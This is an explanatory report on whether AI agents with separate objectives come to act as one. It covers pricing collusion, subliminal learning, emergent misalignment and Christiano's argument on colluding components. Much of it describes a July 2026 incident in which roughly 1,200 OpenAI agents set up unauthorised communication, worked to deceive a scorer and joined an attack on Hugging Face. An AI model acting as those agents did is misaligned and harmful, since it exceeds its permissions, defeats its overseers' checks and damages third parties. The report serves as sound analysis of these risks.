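Tran and Yu tested whether prompted models respond to their market or to the numbers in the prompt. They multiplied every price and cost by ten, as if the currency had changed. This alters nothing real, so sellers that pursued any kind of profit should have kept the same price index. A Qwen3-8B seller's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98, where 1 is the monopoly price. An observer who saw only the second market might have inferred a joint objective from the nearly exact monopoly price. Of the nine prompted models they tested in pricing, only one punished price cuts.

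### Shared conventions

Sellers gain from undercutting one another, but in many situations agents gain only if they make the same choice. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Language-model agents met in pairs, each picked a name from a list, and both scored if the names matched. No agent could see the whole population, yet each population settled on a single name. Populations settled on some names far more often than others, even when agents tested individually had no preference between them.

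A group can acquire such a bias from small differences in how its members react to a mismatch. Suppose 24 agents choose between two names, A and B, and half start with each. When two agents using different names meet, one switches, and 55% of the time it is the agent using B. The population settles on A about 92% of the time. An experimenter who asked an agent that had not yet met any others to pick a name would find no bias, because the difference appears only after a mismatch.

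A convention of this kind is coordination, because the experimenters had already given the agents a reason to match and the group only settled which name to match on. Agents can share a convention and still have different objectives, just as drivers who all keep to the right have different destinations. The group also does not pursue the name it settles on. Ashery and colleagues found that a committed minority that always used another name could convert the rest, whereas a group that aimed to spread its own name would have tried to prevent this.

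### Ten agents and a hidden number

Some tasks require agents to do different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had ten agents each guess a whole number so that the guesses would add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents were told only "too high" or "too low". They did not know the other guesses or the size of the group.

Agents that all behave alike can keep missing the target sum forever. If the target is 125 and all ten agents guess 12, the sum is 120, and if they all then guess 13, it is 130. They succeed only if their guesses differ, for instance if five guess 12 and five guess 13, but no agent can find out which number it should guess.

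Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt gave only the rules. The *persona* prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

To find out whether a group was more than ten separate guessers, Riedl used *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one can learn about one thing from another. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information two sources give about a target into what only one gives, what both give (*redundancy*), and what they give only in combination (*synergy*). The shop's original game shows synergy, since the pair totals 9 or 7 points if price and stock match and 4 if they don't. If both programs choose at random, the owner learns nothing about whether they match from the price or the stock alone,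 but can tell from the two together.

Those random programs would be producing synergy without any coordination. Riedl therefore asked how well the present predicts the future, in three tests:

- The first takes two agents and measures how much their current guesses reveal, only in combination, about their next two guesses.
- The second compares the group with its members. It takes the information that the group's current error gives about its next error, and subtracts what each agent's own guess gives.
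- The third measures how much the guesses of three agents together reveal about the group's next error.

In symbols, the second test is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where V is the group's error and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. If the group's error reveals 0.5 bits about the next one and each of the ten guesses reveals 0.02, then S is 0.3. If each guess reveals 0.08, S is −0.3, even if all ten reveal the same 0.08 bits. The test can therefore miss synergy in a group whose members duplicate one another.

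Riedl compared the results with data in which the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses had been shuffled, and used a separate statistical model to test whether agents kept distinct roles.

| Finding | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about the others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy in the first two tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guesses of three agents predict the group's error | No | No | Yes |
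| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Complementary behaviour directed at the target appeared only under the third prompt. Without that prompt, groups had synergy, but the synergy did not help predict their distance from the goal. Groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high, but neither alone predicted success.

This is limited evidence of effective teamwork. The share of groups that hit the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the second test at the usual 5% threshold, no more than expected by chance, so that result depends on pooling hundreds of groups. Riedl also used only one task. Among the other models tested, the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop alternating between too high and too low, and Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes reasoned in endless loops about how to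 interpret the feedback.

All ten agents in a group were copies of one model, and Riedl gave them their common objective in the prompt, so the experiment can't show separate objectives merging. The agents did develop coordination, but their guesses complemented one another in line with the goal only after Riedl gave them different personas and explicitly told them to think about one another. Programs from different makers already differ, so they may not need personas, but the shop's stocking program has not been instructed to take the pricing program into account.

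In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) want such tests to become standard. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Researchers could then test, and possibly reject, a claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts. They also argue that perfectly synchronised copies can produce only redundancy, because no copy has information that the others lack.

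They note that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, and that researchers disagree about how to measure redundancy, on which the other quantities depend. A high score also doesn't identify an objective, since two programs could show strong synergy about the shop's takings while both worked to lower them.

### Failed and learned cooperation

Learning agents often fail to cooperate when it would benefit all of them. Suppose five boats fish a lake where the stock doubles every month, up to 100 tonnes. If each boat takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the fishing can continue forever. If each takes 15 in the first month, 25 remain and grow to 50, and another 10 each then empties the lake. A single owner of all five boats would limit the total catch to avoid this.

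In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) put groups of language-model agents in charge of shared resources of this kind. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when their prompts led them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Like the third prompt in Riedl's game, these prompts told the agents to think about the group, so the improvement is not evidence that they would have done so unprompted.

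Agents can also learn to cooperate from how their partners respond. Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against three kinds of rival, and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In the first training run of each kind, the results were:

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit-gain index with a copy | Response to a 10% price cut, per unit of the cut |
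|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup over cost | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A seller that repeats the model's last price | To keep its price high | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A seller that cheats by undercutting | To match price cuts | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The last two pairs earn the same profits for different reasons. The model in the second row had learned that undercutting is unprofitable, because its training rival always copied its cuts. It never learned to copy cuts, so a newcomer could undercut it without retaliation. The model in the third row responded to cuts, but its response was strong enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Starting a price war would have deterred the cheating rival and been profitable, but no model learned to do so because the models hardly ever tried it.

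The pair in the second row behaves more like a single firm than any other sellers in these experiments. It stays slightly above the monopoly price, and its price index was 1.17 both before and after Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten. It also does not change its price after a forced cut, as a single owner would not. A change in costs or demand would be a harder test of whether it pursues joint profit. But the two sellers are copies, and each learned to charge high prices from a partner that Tran and Yu had programmed to make undercutting unprofitable.

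## Evidence from modules and models trained separately

Engineers often build one system from parts that learn different tasks. In a self-driving car, one part recognises objects, another plans the route and a third controls the steering. Each is trained to do well on its own measure, and none has good driving as its objective. If the objectives of such parts tended to merge once the parts were connected, this way of building systems would become dangerous as the parts became more capable.

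### Joining parts with different objectives

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended combining AI components with different objectives in *On heterogeneous objectives*, a reply to Yudkowsky, who had written that people who can't accomplish a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do so with two or more. One of Christiano's examples is a generative adversarial network, which pairs a network that produces images with one trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their objectives conflict, but if both played perfectly, the first would produce images just like those in the training data. Real pairs fall short of this, and Christiano could describe their behaviour only by restating the rules of their game, which he thought was acceptable.

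One objection is that designers should train every part for what they really want. Christiano answered that they usually can't express it as feedback. A car maker can measure how far a car strays from its lane, but has no formula for good driving. To the further objection that designers should at least know what the whole system optimises, he replied that people build search engines and operating systems without knowing this. He argued that to prevent disasters, designers only need to define the properties that rule them out.

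He took collusion more seriously. In his example, two agents can each try to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other gains 1. When both steal, each earns 1 if neither interferes and loses 1 if both do. If only one interferes, that agent earns 2. It might seem that each agent will always interfere, so neither will ever steal.

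But both would steal if each could commit to interfering only when the other does. Even without such commitments, both may steal if the situation repeats. An agent that interferes gains an extra point today, but loses a point on every later day if the thefts then stop. Neither agent will interfere if both give each day at least half the weight of the day before. Agents that meet only once might still collude by exchanging messages, reading each other's reasoning or simulating each other. A cautious designer would therefore assume that a system with one part optimised for X and another for Y will end up optimising some combination of the two.

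Christiano doubted that this holds for every system, because it assumes parts that choose their actions for long-term effects. Most neural networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network a little in whatever direction would have reduced its error on the latest examples. Let ℓ(f, B) be the error of a policy f on an input B. If fᵢ is the policy in round i and Bᵢ is the input it received, then for any fixed alternative f′,

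Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ, Bᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ ℓ(f′, Bᵢ) + R,

where R grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the long run, the network does about as well on average as the best fixed policy would have done on the same inputs. An agent that let the other steal would do worse than one that always interfered, so training would remove its tolerance. The comparison also keeps the inputs fixed, so a part gets no credit for inducing another part to send it easier ones.

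The pricing experiments show that this depends on the training method. The Q-learners did not satisfy the inequality, because they kept their prices high when each could have earned more by undercutting the prices its rival actually charged. They learned to raise long-run profit, which depends partly on how a program's price affects its rival's next price.

The guarantee also requires a convex problem, one in which small improvements always lead to the best solution, and training a neural network is not such a problem. Training might therefore produce a network that plans and colludes, although Christiano saw little reason to expect it. He accepted that several agents with long-term goals would probably optimise some combination of those goals. His defence therefore applies much better to a stocking program scored on each order than to a language-model agent that pursues a goal for weeks.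 For systems that might collude, he suggested scoring each decision separately, giving the parts nearly opposite goals, and training them on cases in which they would otherwise collude.

### One loss, or an economy of agents

Engineers can avoid conflict between parts by training them all on one *loss*, a number that measures the whole system's error. If the shop's pricing and stocking programs were two modules of one network, and the loss were the profit the shop missed, the stocking module would learn to leave a shelf bare whenever that raised profit. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) note in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that one optimisation problem couples all the components of such a network, so none has an objective of its own. Since designers chose the shared objective, these networks can't show whether one would arise without anyone intending it.

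Chang and colleagues tried to reach a common goal through agents that do have separate objectives. The idea dates back to at least 1985, when John Holland described agents that bid for the right to act and pay their bids to whichever agents acted before them. Later researchers refined the scheme, for instance by removing agents that had run out of money, but Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that selfish bidding would solve the overall task. Their own version works as follows:

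1. Every agent has one fixed action, and bids for the right to perform it in the current state of the task.
2. The highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid.
3. It then receives any reward that the task gives for its action, plus the highest bid in the next auction.

If γ is the weight of a payment one step later, the winner's gain is

reward + γ × (next highest bid) − (second-highest bid now).

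Suppose the final step earns 0.8 points and γ is 0.9. The agent that can take the final step will bid up to 0.8. An agent that can bring the task to that point expects to receive 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that acts a step earlier expects 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. Payments between agents therefore pass the reward back to agents that never receive it directly. Chang and colleagues proved that every agent bidding the true long-run value of its action is a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the group always takes the best action, although each agent considers only its immediate gain.

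The same auction also has bad equilibria. Suppose the actions of two agents are worth 1 and 2, but the first agent bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues gave every agent a clone with the same action. An agent that bids too high then risks having to pay its clone's bid. Clones also make the two highest bids equal, so each winner pays what the previous winner receives.

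In a test where agents had to move along a row of states to reach a reward, groups without clones failed to find the best route. In some versions they learned to bid almost nothing. In another, the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right, although the reward was on the right. Groups with clones and balanced payments learned fastest. In a different task, agents shifted and rotated images of handwritten digits until a fixed classifier could read them, and the group averaged 0.933 out of 1.

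Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the causal test for a single agent. They trained a group of agents to find a green goal in a two-room maze, then moved the reward to a blue goal. With further training, the group adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. This is good evidence of an objective in effect, because the group responded to the change as a reward maximiser would while each agent still pursued only its own gain from the auctions.

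But the designers chose the reward, the available actions, the auction rule and the number of clones, and when they left something out, the group often failed. The shop's programs have no such arrangement, so when full shelves let the pricing program earn more, the stocking program gets none of the extra margin.

### A coordinator for models from several makers

An auction requires agents that can learn to bid, but in *Trinity*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained only a coordinator and left the other models unchanged. There were seven of these, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, though two were the same Qwen model in different modes. The coordinator is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training adjusts only a few of these, along with an added layer of about 10,000 parameters. On each turn, the coordinator picks a model and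 gives it one of three roles. A *thinker* plans, a *worker* carries out a step, and a *verifier* accepts the answer or asks for changes. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

Xu and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, with 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. Their training method creates about 32 slightly different coordinators, tries each on 16 runs, and averages the more successful ones to make the next version. Selection therefore acts on the whole group, because each coordinator is judged by what the group achieves. Across four benchmarks, the group made 21.9% fewer errors on average than the next best method. It also did better than any of its members alone on four tasks not used in training.

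The seven models' objectives haven't merged, because Trinity never changes their weights. If Xu and colleagues had rewarded short answers, the coordinator would probably have used the same models to produce them. The group's common objective came from a reward that people chose and from a coordinator far less capable than most of the models it directs.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues for building capable systems from deliberately limited agents with separate objectives and permissions, and lists collusion among the problems to solve. It also warns that an unlimited coordinator would bring back the single powerful system the design is supposed to avoid, so it proposes limiting the coordinator too. Trinity suggests that limiting the coordinator's ability would reduce what it can do by itself, but would not stop it from directing the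 whole group towards one objective.

### Do separately trained models represent the world alike?

Even models that are never joined together could become alike because they learn about the same world. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these representations are converging. As vision models and language models grew, they measured the distances between inputs in more similar ways. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are approaching a single statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's concept of an ideal reality.

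Suppose a researcher has 1,024 photographs with captions. For each photograph, the researcher lists the ten others that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to its caption, then counts how many photographs on the first list have their own caption on the second. If the models had nothing in common, about 1% would match by chance. This measure is *local*, whereas a *global* measure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities at once.

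Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that global similarity measures can rise even when models have nothing in common. Larger models usually represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the CKA score that unrelated models would get. They also have more layers, which makes a chance match more likely because researchers often report the best match between any two layers.

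To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions 200 times and recalculated the score each time. If the correct pairing scores 0.6 and the top 5% of shuffled scores start at 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They then measured how closely similarity followed the language model's capability across 204 pairs of vision and language models.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | Correlation with capability, corrected |
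|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models therefore increasingly have the same inputs as neighbours, but there is little evidence that the distances between inputs also match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also describes the match in neighbours as robust. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that even the original study found only a very weak trend with CKA.

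Some of the remaining agreement may come from similar training text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four language models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This pattern is better explained by the models learning which words occur together than by all of them reaching the same deep understanding, though the paper leaves the question open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity independently trained models reliably share.

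### Shared representations and separate objectives

Even if two models represented everything identically, their objectives could rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, because a representation determines what a model can distinguish, not which outcomes it prefers. Suppose two stocking programs describe each item by its expected sales and the days until it expires. Both would place yoghurt near cream and far from rice. But if one maker penalises waste and the other penalises empty shelves, the first program will order little yoghurt and the second a lot.

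Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models can have similar representations early on and still process them differently. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models and compared each pair, splitting the layers at the point where the correctness of a model's answer could first be predicted from its activity. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Similarity was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

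The earlier layers may be less alike than 0.875 suggests. Usama and Chang, who did not use Gröger and colleagues' correction, found that untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 against one another. But each model's lists of numbers are equally long in its early and late layers, so length alone can't explain why similarity falls so much from the early layers to the late ones. Two more models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were also more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, except in mathematics.

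Usama and Chang tested reasoning, not objectives. Still, if models can have similar representations and reason differently, similar representations are poor evidence that the models share an objective. Systems that represent a situation similarly might predict or interpret one another more easily. That could help them coordinate, but it could equally help them compete.

### Subliminal learning

Preferences can pass from one model to another through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything else, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student developed a preference for owls. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named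 the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues could not find the preference in the data by reading many examples or by asking language models to look for it. The preference seldom passed between models with different origins. Numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of that model, but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a common starting point in training.

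They also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided both started with the same weights. A toy network with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows why. Its output on number sequences is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both numbers start at 0. In the teacher, b is 1, so its output on sequences is 1. A student trained to match that output raises a and b equally until each is 0.5. It now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although it was trained only on number sequences. If a different model's output on sequences were a + c, the same training would leave b at 0.

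The proof covers only a single small step, and a model trained for longer can match the teacher's numbers in other ways. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. They used LoRA, which saves computation by leaving a model's weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* sets its size. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an addition of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million for the full table. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

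The effect also depended on the wording of the model's instructions. In one test, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student trained with Qwen's usual instructions mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions, but in 12.9% when given none. Most of the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues switched off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" in the instructions.

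Researchers have offered several explanations of how numbers carry a preference. Nief and colleagues describe a hypothesis by Zur and colleagues that a model can't make one word more likely without also making some unrelated numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect disappears if training skips the few places where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers.

It is uncertain whether subliminal learning is always a product of LoRA, because the most consistent results came from OpenAI's models and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customisation service trains them. Such services commonly use LoRA, so even an effect limited to LoRA could matter for commercial programs. If the shop's programs came from the same base model and one firm trained its program on the other program's output, a preference could spread without anyone noticing. But the experiments mostly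 tested simple preferences, such as a liking for owls, which are very different from an objective that guides a program as circumstances change.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in general. According to Nief and colleagues, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, could become misaligned well beyond those tasks. Turner and colleagues found this effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, in several model families, at different sizes and under different training methods. The change need not be harmful. In later work by Betley's group, models fine-tuned on outdated bird names sometimes behaved as if it were the nineteenth century.

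Emergent misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to a student model. Cloud and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and had it write out its reasoning on mathematics problems. They kept only reasoning that was correct and appeared harmless. A student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

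The toy network suggests a possible explanation. If the same adjustable number affects both a model's code and its general conduct, training the model to write bad code will also change its conduct. This would explain why a model can change in ways that nobody rewarded, but it wouldn't predict which changes will occur.

Emergent misalignment could make separately built programs more alike. If two firms fine-tune different models on sales conversations that mislead customers, both programs might become less honest about other things, including what they report to the shop's owner, even if they never interact. Turner and colleagues' results suggest that this wouldn't require a common base model. But two dishonest programs wouldn't necessarily have the same objective. One might lie to raise margins and the other to hide waste, or both might only have picked up a dishonest style.

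### Ancestry, training and contact

Programs adapted from one base model can share tendencies before they interact, and they can become more alike through subliminal learning if one trains on the other's output. Even then, a self-referring goal such as "my reward" would be a different objective in each program.

The evidence that preferences spread through unrelated data is much weaker for programs with different base models. These programs can still be similar because they learned from overlapping text or because their makers trained them for similar jobs. The best-supported form of convergence between them is agreement on which inputs are alike, which is compatible with any objective.

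To test whether contact makes programs share an objective, a researcher would need to compare programs that have worked together with copies kept apart. Suppose the shop's two programs answer 100 questions about trade-offs, such as whether to give up some margin to keep a regular customer. They agree on 70 answers before the owner installs them and on 85 after a year together. If copies that spent the year in separate shops agree on 82, contact explains only about 3 of the 15 additional agreements, and the rest could come from their makers' updates or from similar customers. If the separated copies still agree on only 70, contact is the likely cause of the increase. The studies of representations and subliminal learning did not include this comparison, so they don't show how much contact alone can do.

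## Evidence from systems in use: pricing software and the 2026 OpenAI agents

Petrol stations in Germany began using pricing software widely in 2017. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI organised themselves without permission, and more than half of them attacked another company. In both cases, systems that nobody had asked to work together affected one another. Neither case was a controlled experiment, so researchers had to reconstruct events from records and couldn't test how the systems responded to a single change.

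### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first empirical study of how pricing software affects competition. The researchers had detailed price data but did not know which gas stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Researchers can rarely find out directly which stations use such software, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*.

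Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the study they wrote with Assad and Xu. To identify stations that had adopted pricing software, the four researchers looked for *structural breaks*, which are sudden, lasting shifts, in how stations set prices. For example, a station that changed its price four times a day and usually took an hour to respond to the station across the road might start changing it nine times a day and responding within ten minutes. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures of its pricing showed such a break within four weeks. By this rule, Clark and Ershov report, about 20% of stations adopted the software, most of them in the summer of 2017.

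The rule can misclassify stations. Its measures include how quickly a station responds to rivals, so a station whose manager began watching competitors more closely could look like one that had adopted the software. Adopters may also differ from other stations, for instance if owners bought the software because business was already improving. To reduce this second problem, Assad and colleagues used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station. This works only if headquarters made no other change at the same time that affected margins.

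Margins rose at stations with local competitors, but not at local monopolies. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The published abstract states this pattern without percentages. The critical review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) gives these estimates from a 2020 version of the study:

| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Change in margins |
|---|---|---|
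| One | That station | None |
| Two | One | None |
| Two | Both | 28% higher |

Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average at stations with competitors. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had put the two increases at nearly 30% and 12%, so the pattern is more certain than the size of the increases.

If the software had only helped stations to forecast demand, monopolies would probably have gained from it too. The results suggest that it weakened competition when rivals both used it. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* goes further and says the study found that algorithms can learn to collude tacitly. But prices alone can't show that the programs learned anything, because price cuts would also be pointless if programmers had written both programs to match each other's cuts immediately.

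Higher margins also don't show how close two stations came to acting as one firm. Calculating the profit-gain index requires both the competitive profit and the monopoly profit, and the monopoly profit is hard to observe in a real market. Suppose margins rise by 28%, from 8 cents a litre to 10.24. If a single owner would have earned 11 cents, the stations have moved about 75% of the way from their old margin to the monopoly margin, but only 28% of the way if a single owner would have earned 16 cents.

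The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can change how competitors respond to each other, and the most natural reading of that change is coordination. It leaves open whether any pair of stations effectively had a joint objective. Researchers could learn more from a station that kept its program while its rival switched to a different one. If the high margins disappeared after the switch, they would have depended on the pairing, as they did for the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso moved to new partners.

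### Rivals that rent the same program

The stations' programs may not have been separate. Harrington (2024) reports that software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. *Algorithmic collusion* notes that it is unclear how far the stations used the same algorithms. It also cites a description of most such software as running in the cloud, with the station and the vendor constantly exchanging data.

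Clark and Ershov discuss collusion in which a software vendor is the hub and the firms that adopt its product are the spokes. If the vendor designs the product to raise competing customers' prices together, the group has a common objective because someone chose it. This differs from the case of programs that learn separately, even if drivers pay the same price for petrol in both.

A shared vendor could also produce a joint objective without intending to. Suppose the grocery shop and a rival across the street each earn 10 points if neither undercuts the other. If one undercuts alone, it earns 13 and the other earns 5. If both undercut, each earns 7. A vendor that supplies only one of the shops will find that undercutting always earns that shop more. But if the vendor supplies both and judges each version of its program by its customers' average score, a version that undercuts scores 7 and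 one that holds prices scores 10. The vendor will keep the version that holds prices, even if nobody there has thought about competition.

The maker judges the two copies by their combined results, so it selects them as a pair. The copies could then, in effect, share the objective of joint profit, although each still receives only its own shop's data. If the maker sold to only one shop in each street, it would select for undercutting instead, so the number of competing shops it supplies matters as much as how its program learns.

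People also influence what pricing software does. In laboratory experiments, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm, and varied how much control they gave up. Many adopted the algorithm, but there was only limited evidence that it increased collusion. Participants repeatedly overrode it or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. A study that assigns algorithms to every seller could therefore overestimate collusion. Overrides also make field data harder to interpret, because a station's response to a rival may come from its program, its manager or both.

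### How the OpenAI agents came to share a project

The OpenAI agents wrote out much of their reasoning, so they left a far more detailed record than the petrol stations did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined that record in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

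From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate. By the end of 13 July, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

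The agents started with different tasks. Each had the same kind of goal, to pass its own task, but one agent could pass while another failed. Two circumstances gave them a reason to work together. First, many tasks were impossible to pass without cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

Second, the agents believed they all faced the same scorer. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would inspect the record of each agent's work and reject any flag not obtained by the intended route. So although the group found a general way to work out the flags within hours, the agents thought the flags would not be enough. Agents with unrelated tasks now had the same problem, and a method of fooling the scorer would be a non-rival means, since all of them could use it.

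The belief was false, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, because OpenAI had not implemented this inspection. Much of the agents' joint effort went into a problem they didn't have. If the agents with impossible tasks had known this, they would have had much less reason to keep working together. The common project therefore depended on a shared mistake as well as on each agent's own objective.

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. At first they mostly asked for help and shared ideas. By 10 July most messages concerned ways to deceive the scorer, and the next day the attack on Hugging Face became the main topic. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked rather than answers to their tasks.

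### Division of labour

The agents had no assigned leader. The one that opened the board met another with the same task but a much larger budget, and passed on its notes. This successor, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], judged that too many agents were duplicating work and began to direct them. During its active periods, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it, often through other agents.

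PHASEONE[big] was influential but did not control the group. Other agents issued about 90% of the assignments even while it was active, and coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in the attack often specialised in one line of work, which they called a lane.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a file, tell others to hold off, or veto a proposal. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures and together sent 429 signed messages. But some agents acted on signed messages without checking the signatures.

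Some of these similarities probably came from the agents' common origin. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox that no other agent used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it.

### Agents that risked their own runs

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. PHASEONE[big] assigned several agents to recruit volunteers, mainly from agents with little budget left. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while giving the others useful information.

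In the earlier example of corrupted sales records, a program might pay for a discovery because it expected help or payment later. An agent can't receive either after its run ends, so this expectation doesn't explain the most extreme sacrifices well. Obedience or concern for other agents might explain them instead. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, and they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

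Some volunteers also had little to lose. Many agents believed they had disqualified themselves by seeing a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Suppose an experiment would end the volunteer's own chance of passing but raise the chance for each of 200 other agents by one percentage point, adding two passes on average. A volunteer with a 5% chance of passing should accept if it values another agent's pass at more than 2.5% of its own. With a 90% chance, it should accept only if it values another agent's pass at more than 45% of its own. A sacrifice by an agent that expects to fail is therefore weak evidence that it shares the group's objective.

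One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others pressed it. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. It appears to have gone ahead after a third agent told it that it had nothing to lose and should keep its word.

The agent that first proposed one type of experiment had prepared its own version, but removed it minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the benefit did not justify the risk to its own task. An agent that valued every other agent's success as much as its own might have accepted a larger risk. These cases suggest that agents gave some weight to the group but still cared about their own results, and that the balance varied between agents.

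### Reasons for joining and refusing

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
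| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or it was part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To get their target software reset | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

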